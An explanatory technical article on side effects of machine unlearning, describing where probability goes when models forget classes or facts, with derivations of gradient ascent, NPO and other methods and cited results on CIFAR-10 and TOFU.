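# Side effects of machine unlearning: when forgotten inputs collapse onto default responses

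## What unlearning does, and what a model can say instead

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some part of what it learned, such as a class of images, a person's private details, a copyrighted book, or the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous. Deleting the relevant training data doesn't change a model already trained on it, and training a new model without that data can be prohibitively expensive, so most methods edit the existing model. Much of the motive comes from privacy law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their data. Concerns about copyright and misuse account for much of the rest.

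It is less obvious what the edited model does when someone asks about the missing subject. In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) took a classifier that sorts small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories of animals and vehicles, and made it forget "cat". Their method finds the directions in the network's internal activations that set cats apart from everything else and projects those directions out of the weights. The edited model still has to answer when it is shown a cat. It put a large share of the cats into the other animal categories, and most of those into "dog". The original model's most common error with cats was also to mistake them for dogs, which it did with 8.0% of them. It mistook 3.1% for birds, the next most common error.

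The last step of the classifier forces an answer. For each category $i$ the network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The ten probabilities always sum to one. Suppose a photograph got 0.90 for "cat" before the edit and 0.10 for the other nine categories together. If unlearning cuts the 0.90 to nearly zero, the other nine must share nearly all of the total, because there is no eleventh output for "none of these". A language model has the same constraint for each token (a word or piece of a word), although it can write "I don't know". An image generator has no list of answers, but it also returns a picture for every prompt.

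The forget set is the examples, facts or concept that the model should lose, and the retain set is whatever it should keep. A method's selectivity is how far it changes the model's behaviour on the forget set while leaving everything else as it was. Researchers judge success by comparing the edited model with a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, states the goal as a minimisation: among all the output distributions that a method can reach, find the one closest to the retrained model's.

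These definitions are clear for CIFAR-10, where the forget set is one class and the retain set is the other nine. They are less clear for language models. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that a language model's retain set is every fact unrelated to the target, an enormous set that nobody has written down.

### The main families of method

Ordinary training lowers a model's error on its examples. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set, so each step makes the recorded answer less probable. Ren and colleagues write its loss as the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the forget-set answer $y$ for the prompt $x$. This logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the method keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and it can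 badly damage the model's other abilities. Many versions add a second term that keeps training the model on a retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO treats the forget-set answer as the worse one and supplies no better one:

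$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the answer's present probability divided by its probability before unlearning, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As $r$ approaches zero, the loss approaches its lower bound of zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this bound with making the process more stable. Differentiating the loss gives each example the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and approaches zero as the answer becomes improbable. The forget terms of gradient ascent and NPO both penalise the old answer and contain nothing about a new one.

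Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU trains the activations of an intermediate layer to match one fixed random vector on forget-set text, and to stay close to those of a frozen copy of the model on retain-set text. On forget-set text, the later layers then receive nearly the same noise whatever the question was. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in each token and so produces wrong or nonsensical answers. In their measurements on biology and cybersecurity questions, the edited model's top logits shifted downwards, which fits this argument.

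The remaining families do supply a new answer. Random relabelling gives each forgotten image a wrong label, chosen uniformly at random, and trains the model on these images alongside the correctly labelled retain set. Refusal training teaches a language model to answer forget-set questions with a reply such as "I don't know". With image generators, developers can redirect the erased concept to a substitute, often a generic one, called an anchor concept. For example, they can train the model until a prompt for a named painter's style produces what the prompt "a painting" would have produced.

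Erasure removes information from the model, so that nobody can read it from the model's internals or easily restore it. Suppression stops the model from outputting information that it still contains. Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intend rather than by what the methods achieve. They class gradient ascent and NPO as erasure, and refusal training, wrong labels and RMU as suppression.

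### Where forgotten inputs land

An output that a model gives to many different inputs, whatever they ask, is a default response. Output collapse is the concentration of a model's answers to many forgotten inputs on one or a few default responses. Collapse is only one possible outcome, since a forgotten input has at least six places to land:

| Landing place | Example | Designed or accidental |
|---|---|---|
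| Near neighbour | A cat photograph comes out as "dog" | Mostly accidental, though a few classifier methods aim for it |
| Refusal | "I don't know" | Designed in refusal training; accidental when it reaches questions that the model should still answer (over-refusal) |
| Generic substitute | An ordinary painting in place of a named painter's style | Designed, through an anchor concept |
| Plausible wrong answer | A fluent biography with the wrong birthplace | Designed where developers train on incorrect answers, otherwise accidental |
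| Flat distribution | Nine categories at about 11% each | The nominal target of random relabelling |
| Degenerate text | One word over and over | Accidental after gradient ascent; a foreseeable by-product of RMU |

The purest designed default comes from a method that does not change the model's weights. In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) store the average internal activation for questions about an author the model should forget. When the activation for a new exchange is too close to that average, their filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed message about a removal request. Every blocked question gets the same text, so the responses are totally concentrated on one default, as the designers intended.

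An unlearning method can also push a model towards particular wrong answers when its design favours none of them. When random relabelling is used to forget one class out of ten, a classifier that minimised the relabelling loss without memorising which image got which label would give each of the nine wrong classes a probability of one ninth. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran the method on each CIFAR-10 class in turn, in three versions that differed only in which weights could change. For all ten classes, the three versions agreed on the most frequent wrong answer. Some answer would come top even in an almost flat spread, so the evidence of a lean is the agreement between versions. Habbati and colleagues attribute this agreement to the geometry of the features that the network had already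 learned.

Forgotten inputs can also spread across several neighbouring classes. One method in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) removed "willow tree" from a classifier for CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred finer categories. The classifier then labelled 25% of the willows "palm tree", 17% "forest" and 14% "oak tree", with the other 44% going elsewhere. Whether to call that collapse depends partly on how one measures concentration and partly on what one compares it with.

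### The retrained reference as a baseline

Kodge and colleagues also trained a classifier from scratch without any cats, and it too labeled many cats as dogs. Dogs were presumably the most similar to cats of the nine categories it knew. Much of the unlearned model's mislabeling is therefore what any classifier would do with an unfamiliar animal, though without this comparison it would look like damage from the editing.

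Concentration therefore counts as a side effect of unlearning only if the retrained reference does not show it too. This condition is not sufficient, because the concentration may be intended. A fixed refusal message may be far more concentrated than anything the reference would produce, but its designers chose it for the forget set, so it is a side effect only when it appears on questions the model should still answer.

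The strongest support for insisting on the baseline comes from cases where the reference is *more* concentrated than the unlearned models. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, removed "automobile" from CIFAR-10. A model that had never seen an automobile mostly answered "truck". To put a number on the resemblance, they took each model's logit for "truck" and fitted a simple classifier that separates real trucks from the other retained categories by that one number. Then they fed in automobiles and counted how many landed on the truck side:

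| Model | Automobiles that pass for trucks |
|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 90% |
| After random relabelling | 35% |
| After gradient ascent | 17% |
| After their own method, which aims to copy the reference's bias | 84% |

By this measure, the standard methods spread their predictions for forgotten automobiles too widely across classes, or at least give them truck scores that are too low. The low scores leak private information, because an attacker can use them to tell that the model was once trained on automobiles. This error is the opposite of collapse, and a researcher who took an even spread as the ideal would have wrongly rated the models higher for it.

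This probably doesn't contradict the result of Habbati and colleagues, where random relabelling leaned towards particular classes. They recorded which label scored highest, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured the size of one logit. A forgotten image can have a neighbouring class as its most likely label and still have a much lower logit for that class than a genuine member does.

The retrained model that serves as the baseline often does not exist. Even for image classifiers, Kodge and colleagues had to do without it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, because of the cost of training. In *Generative Model Unlearning*, a survey of text, image and audio generators, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that equivalence to a retrained model is the wrong goal for such systems. Retraining is usually unaffordable. Weights similar to a retrained model's are neither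 necessary nor sufficient for suppressing an output, and information about the target can remain in paraphrases and associations after the exact wording has gone.

The test here compares outputs, so the objection about weights does not apply to it, but the objection about cost does. One way around that objection is to use an artificial forget set. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes how the TOFU benchmark fine-tunes language models on questions and answers about invented authors, which makes it feasible to produce matching models that were not trained on the authors in the forget set. There is no such shortcut for hazardous knowledge scattered through the original training text. The original model's answers about people or substances that do not exist would be a reasonable stand-in, but they are a guess at the reference, so any claim of a side effect that rests on them is weaker.

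### What "attractor" means

In unlearning, an attractor is an output, or small group of outputs, that a model gives for many different forgotten inputs. For example, "dog" is an attractor for forgotten cats. The term doesn't imply any mechanism, and an attractor isn't necessarily a side effect of unlearning, since the retrained reference may have the same one.

The word "attractor" has an older and stricter meaning in the study of dynamical systems, where, confusingly, the term "unlearning" also appears. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, simulated networks of 30 to 1,000 simple neurons, each either on or off, which keep updating one another until nothing changes. The network's memories are the states in which it comes to rest, and a fragment of a memory is enough to make it settle into the whole memory. These resting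 states are fixed-point attractors in the stricter sense.

Far more random starting points led to some memories than to others, which the three nicknamed the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem. To correct it, they started the network at random, let it settle, and slightly weakened whichever state it reached. In a network of 32 neurons with five stored memories, the easiest memory to reach was at first three times as accessible as the hardest, but only 1.4 times as accessible after unlearning. The procedure also made the network less likely to settle into spurious memories that nobody had stored. Unlearning in 1983 was thus a way to correct an over-popular response, whereas the worry about modern unlearning is that it creates one. The mechanics also differ, because an image classifier computes its answer in a single pass rather than by settling into a state.

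Chytas and Singh use "concept attractor" for a region inside a language model where the activations for related prompts converge. In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, the activations for questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom start far apart and are close together by layer 24. They conjecture that the layers act like a contracting map that draws related prompts into a shared region. Such clusters form even in models that have not undergone unlearning. They group inputs by subject but don't determine the model's answer, so questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom can fall in the same cluster and still get different, correct replies.

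## Theory: where the removed probability goes

A model's output probabilities must sum to one, so when unlearning lowers the probability of one answer, the others must gain the same total amount. This constraint doesn't determine which answers gain it. The removed probability could spread evenly over thousands of outputs or move entirely to a single one.

### Proportional shares, and why they are wrong for gradient ascent

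The simplest account divides the freed probability among the remaining answers in proportion to what each had before. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, set it out for a language model that is choosing its next token. Let $t$ be the token to forget and $s$ the runner-up, which is often a synonym of $t$. If unlearning leaves the ratios between all the other tokens unchanged, then by the time $p_t$ reaches zero the runner-up has risen from $p_s$ to

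$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

With $p_t = 0.60$ and $p_s = 0.25$, the runner-up's probability rises to 0.625. The model no longer produces the word, but it now produces a synonym that reveals the same information.

This is exactly right for a filter that deletes one output and rescales the rest. For gradient ascent it rests on an assumption, which Zhai and colleagues state, that the change in the softmax's normalising sum affects all the other tokens equally. Differentiating the loss shows that it doesn't. Gradient ascent minimises

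$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative is $1-p_t$ with respect to the forgotten token's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit $z_j$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_t = -\eta\,(1-p_t), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad (j \neq t)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its probability. For any two remaining answers $i$ and $j$, this multiplies the ratio $p_i/p_j$ by $e^{\eta(p_i-p_j)}$, which is greater than one whenever $i$ was already more likely than $j$. The most likely alternative therefore gains more than its proportional share.

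The numbers below are calculated from the update rule for four possible answers and steps of size 1. They are not measurements from any paper.

| | Forgotten answer | Runner-up | Third | Fourth | Runner-up's share of the non-target total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.625 |
| After 1 step | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 | 0.66 |
| After 2 steps | 0.266 | 0.527 | 0.143 | 0.064 | 0.72 |
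| After 3 steps | 0.102 | 0.712 | 0.132 | 0.054 | 0.79 |
| After 5 steps | 0.004 | 0.934 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.94 |
| Proportional account, forgotten answer at zero | 0 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

The first step removes 0.146 of probability from the forgotten answer, and about 77% of that goes to the runner-up. The third answer's probability rises for two steps and then starts to fall, because by then probability is moving to the runner-up from all the other answers as well as from the forgotten one.

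In this idealised setting, gradient ascent keeps updating the model indefinitely, so nearly all the probability eventually moves to the runner-up. For a single example, NPO's shrinking weight changes the length of each step but not its direction, so NPO follows almost the same path more and more slowly. Its bound limits how concentrated the probability becomes in a given amount of training, but the probability still moves towards the runner-up.

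Zhai and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by pulling the $K$ highest logits towards a common value, so that no single runner-up token receives the removed probability. As evidence for their diagnosis, they report that with $K=1$, where only the top token's logit moves, their score for the model's general usefulness fell to about 0.0001. The score recovered as $K$ grew, with little further improvement beyond 5,000. They attribute the fall to probability shifting onto synonyms. This is doubtful, because the score covers only retained and real-world subjects, and answering a forgotten question with a synonym wouldn't lower it. The result shows that the $K=1$ version damages the model, but not where the probability went.

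### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this pull towards the most likely outputs the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It is best known from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer and lower that of a rejected one. But *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the preferred answer can also become less probable during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) traces this to lowering the rejected answer's probability, which concentrates probability on outputs that already have the most. The effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely.

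The update rule above explains that last point. With the same four probabilities, suppressing the answer at 0.05 instead of the one at 0.60 raises the top answer from 0.60 to 0.71 after one step of size 1, while the other two fall from 0.25 to 0.21 and from 0.10 to 0.07. The suppressed answer lost less than 0.04, so most of the top answer's gain came from the other two. Gradient ascent reaches this situation late in training and still applies full-strength updates, whereas NPO's updates shrink.

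All of this treats the logits as free to move independently, whereas a real network changes them through weights that every input shares. Ren and Sutherland's framework adds the missing part. To first order, one training step on a forget example $u$ changes the log-probability of a candidate answer $o$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi(o) = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(o)\, \mathcal{K}(o,u)\, \mathcal{G}(u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For gradient ascent, its entries are the $1-p_t$ and $-p_j$ derived earlier. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a weight change made for one example moves the logits of another. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability and enforces the constraint that probabilities sum to one. The table of four answers is the special case in which $\mathcal{K}$ is the identity matrix. The formula requires small steps and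 a $\mathcal{K}$ that stays nearly constant during training. A long run of gradient ascent can violate both conditions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied the idea to unlearning. They used TOFU's invented authors, with a forget set of 10%, and a small Llama 3.2 model. Before unlearning, they sampled varied answers to the forget questions and sorted them by probability into a high band (the top 20%), a middle band (the next 40%) and a low band. A language model acting as judge found that answers in the high band were closest in meaning to the originals. Li and colleagues then tracked the log-probability of each band during training:

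- Under gradient ascent, the high band first gained probability and later lost it, as the updates wrecked the model.
- Under NPO, the high band gained and kept its gains.

The judge also rated NPO's final answers much closer in meaning to the originals than the retrained reference's answers were. For example, when asked which language one invented author writes in, the NPO model still gave English as the answer, in different words.

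That is good evidence for the direction of the shift but weaker evidence for its size. The bands contain only sampled answers, and a rise in their log-probability isn't enough to determine what fraction of the removed probability they received.

The squeezing effect concentrates probability separately for each input, but an attractor requires many inputs to produce the same output. Squeezing produces an attractor for forgotten cat photographs because "dog" is the runner-up for many of them. With questions about authors, the runner-up is a different paraphrase for each question, so squeezing alone would produce hundreds of rewordings and no common default. Some further mechanism must explain why a language model gives one response to everything, and the shared weights in $\mathcal{K}$ are the obvious candidate.

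As a remedy, Li and colleagues penalise the likely alternatives along with the forgotten answer. One version spreads the penalty over the model's top few tokens at each position, and another samples whole high-probability answers and adds them to the forget set. In their tests, both versions steadily lowered the high band instead of raising it. The gains on TOFU's combined score for forgetting and usefulness were modest. With the 10% forget set and the smallest model, the two versions scored 0.59 and 0.61, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained reference.

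### The probability seesaw

How much probability unlearning can move depends on the original distribution. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning, on a dataset of simulated private information. They describe a "probability seesaw", in which lowering one token's probability raises that of others, and found that the outcome differed between two models.

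Before unlearning, Llama 2 assigned high probability to several tokens. After NPO, the token originally ranked second became the most likely, which can itself leak private information. Gradient ascent also suppressed the new top-ranked tokens, leaving the probability scattered over random tokens. Gemma initially assigned nearly all the probability to one token. Suppressing that token left a flatter distribution over random tokens, without making the second-ranked token dominant.

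The update rule fits the Gemma result. If every alternative starts close to zero, the differences $p_i - p_j$ are also close to zero, so for a while the ratios barely change, the proportional account is nearly correct, and a flat tail stays flat. The scatter in Llama 2 after gradient ascent is harder to explain, because with free logits ever more probability would have gone to the runner-up. The scatter is consistent with the late stage that Li and colleagues observed, when gradient ascent destroyed the high band's earlier gains. Shared weights are probably responsible, since lowering one answer also lowers others that depend on the same internal features. None of these derivations predicts which token, if any, becomes dominant at that stage.

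The comparison is limited because it covers only two models, and Llama 2 and Gemma differ in size and training as well as in how peaked their predictions are. In this analysis, Xu and colleagues also used modified versions of GA and NPO that train on the retain set and update only the parameters judged most relevant to the forget set.

### Partial model collapse: concentration on purpose

In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) deliberately concentrate probability as a way to unlearn. Model collapse is the loss of variety in a generative model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Their method, partial model collapse, causes this loss only for the questions in the forget set.

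They begin with a distribution over a fixed list of categories, fitted by counting. They keep $m$ data points from the categories that should survive and delete the rest. In each round, they draw $n$ samples from the current distribution, add them to the $m$ kept points, and fit a new distribution by counting. By their lemma, the probability of every category without kept points tends to zero.

The idea of the proof is to treat the rounds as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process with states it can enter but never leave. If a category without kept points draws no samples in some round, its fitted probability becomes zero and it can never be sampled again. When such a category has probability $\pi$, it receives on average $n\pi$ samples among the $m+n$ points, so its probability is multiplied by $n/(m+n)$ per round on average. If there are as many kept points as samples, its probability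 halves each round on average.

Without any kept points, that factor is one, so no category shrinks on average. Chance still eliminates categories one after another until a single category has all the probability, which is total collapse. The kept points prevent this by holding the surviving categories near their proportions in the kept data. The lemma therefore guarantees that the unwanted categories disappear, but it doesn't imply that a single default replaces them.

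Nobody can list all the possible answers to a question as categories, so the version for language models uses a reward. The model writes $n$ answers to a forget question, and a random rule picks one of them, with probability

$$\Pr[\hat{x} = x_i] = \frac{e^{r(x_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $r$ scores each answer, for example by how much it differs from the original model's answer, and a lower temperature $\tau$ favours high scores more strongly. Each round trains the model on the chosen answer and, as usual, on the retain set. Scholten and colleagues prove that, as the rounds repeat, the expected value of $e^{r}$ converges to its maximum and its variance converges to zero. The proof assumes that the original model gives some probability to answers with the maximum reward and that there are no sampling or fitting errors.

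That last assumption separates the theorem from the lemma that motivates it. Scholten and colleagues attribute the loss of categories mainly to sampling error, but the theorem excludes sampling error, so its result must come from the selection of high-reward answers. The theorem also shows only that the variance of the reward vanishes, so the text can still vary. A refusal, a vague sentence and an invented fact could all earn the maximum reward, and a model that alternated among them would satisfy the theorem.

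Training towards a chosen token moves the logits in the opposite way from gradient ascent. It raises that token's logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the strongest competitor loses the most. The method also never trains against the forgotten answer. Scholten and colleagues say that training against it can distort its probability even in unrelated contexts.

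### Equal loss, different outputs

Developers often tune unlearning by watching the loss on the forget set. For a classifier, that loss is the average of $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the correct class, so it doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. A loss of 4.4 corresponds to a $p_t$ of about 1.2%. The other 98.8% could be on one wrong class or spread evenly over nine without changing the loss.

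Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive how far a model's outputs end up from those of the retrained reference. They start with gradient difference, which minimises the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. For linear regression, the gap on any set of inputs $a$ is exactly

$$\text{gap}_a = \frac{\rho}{n}\, K_{af}\left(I - \frac{\rho}{n} K_{ff}\right)^{-1} e_f$$

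where $n$ is now the number of training examples. The vector $e_f$ holds the retrained reference's errors on the forget set. $K_{ff}$ measures how distinctive the forget examples are, given the retain data, and how much they overlap. $K_{af}$ measures how strongly changes aimed at the forget set carry over to the inputs $a$. The formula holds only while $\rho/n$ times the largest eigenvalue of $K_{ff}$ stays below one.

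With a single forget example, $K_{ff}$ is a scalar, and the gap on that example is $e_f\,\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa = \rho K_{ff}/n$. The unlearned model's error is twice the reference's at $\kappa = 0.5$ and ten times at $\kappa = 0.9$. Gradient difference overshoots the reference because it fits against the forgotten data, which the reference ignores. At $\rho = 0$ the gap vanishes, because the method is then ordinary training on the retain set.

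For neural networks, the formula is an approximation that holds near the reference. Zhao and colleagues tested it there on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. For gradient difference, NPO and its variant SimNPO, the correlations between predicted and actual gaps on the forget set were 0.89 to 0.98, but the relative errors ranged from 25% to 84%. The predictions were uninformative for pure gradient ascent, which breaks models most severely and has no retain term to keep it near the reference.

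Their main MNIST comparison removed one digit at a time from a small network. Four methods finished with almost the same forget loss, between 4.368 and 4.404, and none classified any of the forgotten digits correctly. The typical distance between their logits and the reference's nevertheless differed about 58-fold:

| Method | Typical logit gap from the retrained reference, forgotten digit |
|---|---|
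| SimNPO | 0.009 |
| NPO | 0.032 |
| Gradient difference | 0.038 |
| Projected gradient difference, which avoids directions that would disturb the retain set | 0.509 |

SimNPO's close match comes from a forget term that was practically switched off, not from better forgetting. At the default setting, the weights on the forget examples had shrunk to about 0.0001, which left the model near the reference. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the settings of SimNPO and NPO, the two methods swapped behaviour. The gaps also measure distance without direction, so a large gap could mean that the model classified the forgotten digits mostly as one wrong digit or as many different ones. Distinguishing these cases requires the predicted classes.

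## Image classifiers: which class forgotten images are assigned to

Classifiers make it easiest to see where forgotten inputs go because they have few possible answers. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 1,000 test images each, so a researcher can record the top-1 prediction (the class with the highest probability) for every test image of the forgotten class and list the results in full. The researcher also doesn't have to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

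Retraining a reference model is also practical at this scale. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained three references without automobiles, and all three gave similar results. The share of automobiles classified as trucks had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. Habbati and colleagues trained a separate reference for every class they removed. These models were trained for 40 passes through the data, compared with 182 for the originals, so they differ from the originals in more than the missing class.

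### What similarity produces without any unlearning

Kodge and colleagues illustrate their method on a toy problem with four classes of points in a plane. The trained classifier divides the plane into four regions, one for each class. A classifier trained without any red points must still assign every location to some class, so the other three regions expand to fill the old red one. Each location there usually goes to the nearest class. The model edited to forget the red class also divides the red region among the closest classes.

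The edit has this effect because of what it leaves in place. At each layer, let $P_f$ be a matrix that projects activations onto the directions most used by the forget examples, and let $P_r$ do the same for the retain examples. The method computes

$$P_{\text{dis}} = P_f(I - P_r)$$

which keeps the directions that matter for red points and drops those that the other classes also use. It then changes the weights so that each layer behaves as if its input $x$ were $x - xP_{\text{dis}}$. A red point keeps roughly what it has in common with the other classes, and the rest of the network classifies it by that.

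The toy example measures nearness as distance in a plane, but for photographs nearness depends on the features the network has learned, so the example can't show that real images behave the same way. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues provide better evidence. They retrained a model without each CIFAR-10 class in turn, and every time it assigned images of the missing class mostly to a few similar classes. On CIFAR-100, the nearest class for beavers the model hadn't been trained on was "shrew".

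### Why the original model's second choices are a poor guide

The proportional account fails to predict these assignments for retrained models, as it did for gradient ascent. It requires no retraining, because it takes the original model's probabilities, deletes the forgotten class $y_f$ and rescales the rest. This gives each remaining class $y$ a probability $\tilde p(y \mid x)$ for an image $x$. For both automobiles and frogs, the retrained models concentrated their predictions on similar classes much more than the rescaled probabilities did.

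The update rule for ordinary training may explain this. It lowers the strongest competitor's logit the most, and for automobiles that competitor was "truck". The original model therefore gives "truck" a low probability on automobile images partly because it was trained on them. In a model that never saw an automobile, training never lowered the "truck" logit for these images, so it stays high.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues correct for this by tilting the rescaled probabilities towards similar classes. They give each remaining class a similarity score $s_y$, calculated from the angle between its weights in the final layer and those of the forgotten class. Then they ask for the distribution that has a chosen average similarity and otherwise stays as close as possible to $\tilde p$, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between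 two distributions. Solving this with Lagrange multipliers makes $\log(q/\tilde p)$ a constant plus a multiple of $s_y$, so the answer is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\tilde p(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta s_y}}{\sum_{j \neq y_f} \tilde p(j \mid x)\, e^{\beta s_j}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives plain rescaling, and larger values move more probability to the most similar classes. The unlearning method, tilted reweighting, trains the model to output $q^*$ on forgotten images while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.

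They tested the effect of $\beta$ by forgetting automobiles and measuring how many then passed for trucks on the "truck" logit:

| Target for forgotten automobiles | Pass for trucks | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rescaling ($\beta = 0$) | 47% | 94% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 76% | 94% |
| $\beta = 10$, the default | 82% | 94% |
| $\beta = 15$ | 88% | 94% |
| $\beta = 20$ | 99% | 78% |
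| Retrained reference | 90% | 95% |

Plain rescaling gets only about halfway to the reference, and a small tilt corrects most of the shortfall. At the default setting, the factor $e^{\beta s_y}$ for "truck" is only about 1.4 times the average for the other eight classes. At $\beta = 20$, the model classifies more automobiles as trucks than the reference does, and its accuracy on everything else is much worse.

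Another comparison suggests that a forgotten image's new label depends more on its original class than on the individual photograph. A version that computed similarity separately for each photograph scored 66%, compared with 82% for one that used a single set of scores for all automobiles. An automobile that looks a little like a ship apparently still gets mostly the same labels as other automobiles. This evidence is limited because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reused the settings from the shared scores and did not tune the per-photograph version separately.

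### How unlearned models compare

An attacker needs little access to detect unlearning from the same logit. In one version of the test, the attacker trained a single reference model on images that the original model had never used, and could still clearly detect most unlearning methods.

The next table gives the average result over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. It also shows the accuracy of a different attack, U-LiRA, which learns from example models to tell an unlearned model's predictions from a retrained model's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an accuracy near 50% is best.

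| Method | Forgotten images that pass for the nearest class | U-LiRA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 95% | (50% is ideal) |
| Tilted reweighting | 96% | 71% |
| Further training on the retain set only | 85% | 73% |
| The projection method of Kodge and colleagues | 67% | 79% |
| Random relabelling | 49% | 97% |
| Gradient ascent | 28% | 84% |
| SCRUB, which trains a copy to match the original except on the forget set | 10% | 72% |
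| SalUn, random relabelling restricted to selected weights | 10% | 98% |

Apart from tilted reweighting, further training on the retain set comes closest to the reference on the first test. This is the simplest method, and it has no loss term for forgotten images, so, like retraining, it doesn't specify which class they should be assigned to. Methods that train directly against the old answer, or towards a new one, mostly end up further from the reference.

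The two tests give very different results for SCRUB. It almost never reproduces the resemblance to the nearest class, yet it is about as hard to detect with U-LiRA as tilted reweighting. Matching the wrong class that the reference predicts most often therefore does not guarantee that a model is undetectable. An attacker is still right 71% of the time against tilted reweighting, which was designed to copy the reference.

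The gap between random relabelling and SalUn is also odd, since both train on wrong labels, though they change different weights. Habbati and colleagues varied only which weights were changed and found almost no difference in how recoverable the forgotten class was. Some of this gap may therefore come from other training settings.

### How confident the reassignment is

A top-1 prediction records only which class has the highest probability. If a ten-class model gives the forgotten class zero probability, another class can rank first with just over 11%. A classifier could therefore label every forgotten horse image as a ship while giving the other eight classes almost the same probability as ship.

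Unlearned models seem to assign forgotten images to new classes with less confidence than they classify genuine members of those classes. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) found that the models gave substantially lower probabilities to their predictions when they assigned real forgotten images to retained classes than when they classified retained images correctly. They use this pattern to support a method of relearning a class without any data, which treats artificial points with low confidence as markers of nearby class boundaries.

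The finding fits the low "truck" logits after standard unlearning, but it is not evidence of damage by itself. The comparison group contains only retained images that the model classified correctly, and classifiers tend to be more confident on those than on images they misclassify. A fairer comparison would use the retrained reference's confidence on the same forgotten images. If the reference confidently classifies automobiles as trucks, then an unlearned model's lower confidence is abnormal.

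### Removing the preference on purpose

*One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) aims to make a classifier completely undecided about forgotten images. A classifier's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the output layer computes the logits from that. The method adds a training penalty that pulls the feature vectors of all forgotten images towards the origin, where every number is zero. In practice, the penalty acts on the length of the logit vector, while ordinary training on the retain set continues.

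When the logit vector is short, the class probabilities are nearly equal. If its length is at most $r$, no two logits differ by more than $\sqrt{2}\,r$, so no class is more than $e^{\sqrt{2}\,r}$ times as likely as another. With $r = 0.1$ that factor is 1.15, so all ten classes, including the forgotten one, have probabilities close to 10%.

This collapse differs from the one that sends automobiles to "truck". The features of every forgotten image converge on one point, but no class receives much of the probability. Counting top-1 predictions could therefore be badly misleading. If the features converged perfectly, every forgotten image would produce the same ten probabilities. Unless the top values tied exactly, the count would put every forgotten image in the same class, even though that class was only negligibly more probable than the others.

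Jung and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning the retrained model as a target. First, methods judged by their outputs often leave the forgotten class intact in the features, where a simple linear map can recover it. Second, some forget sets consist of scattered individual images instead of a whole class. A model retrained without one photograph of a horse will usually still recognise that horse, because it has seen thousands of others. Imitating the retrained model then changes almost nothing, whereas contraction makes the model useless on the deleted photograph.

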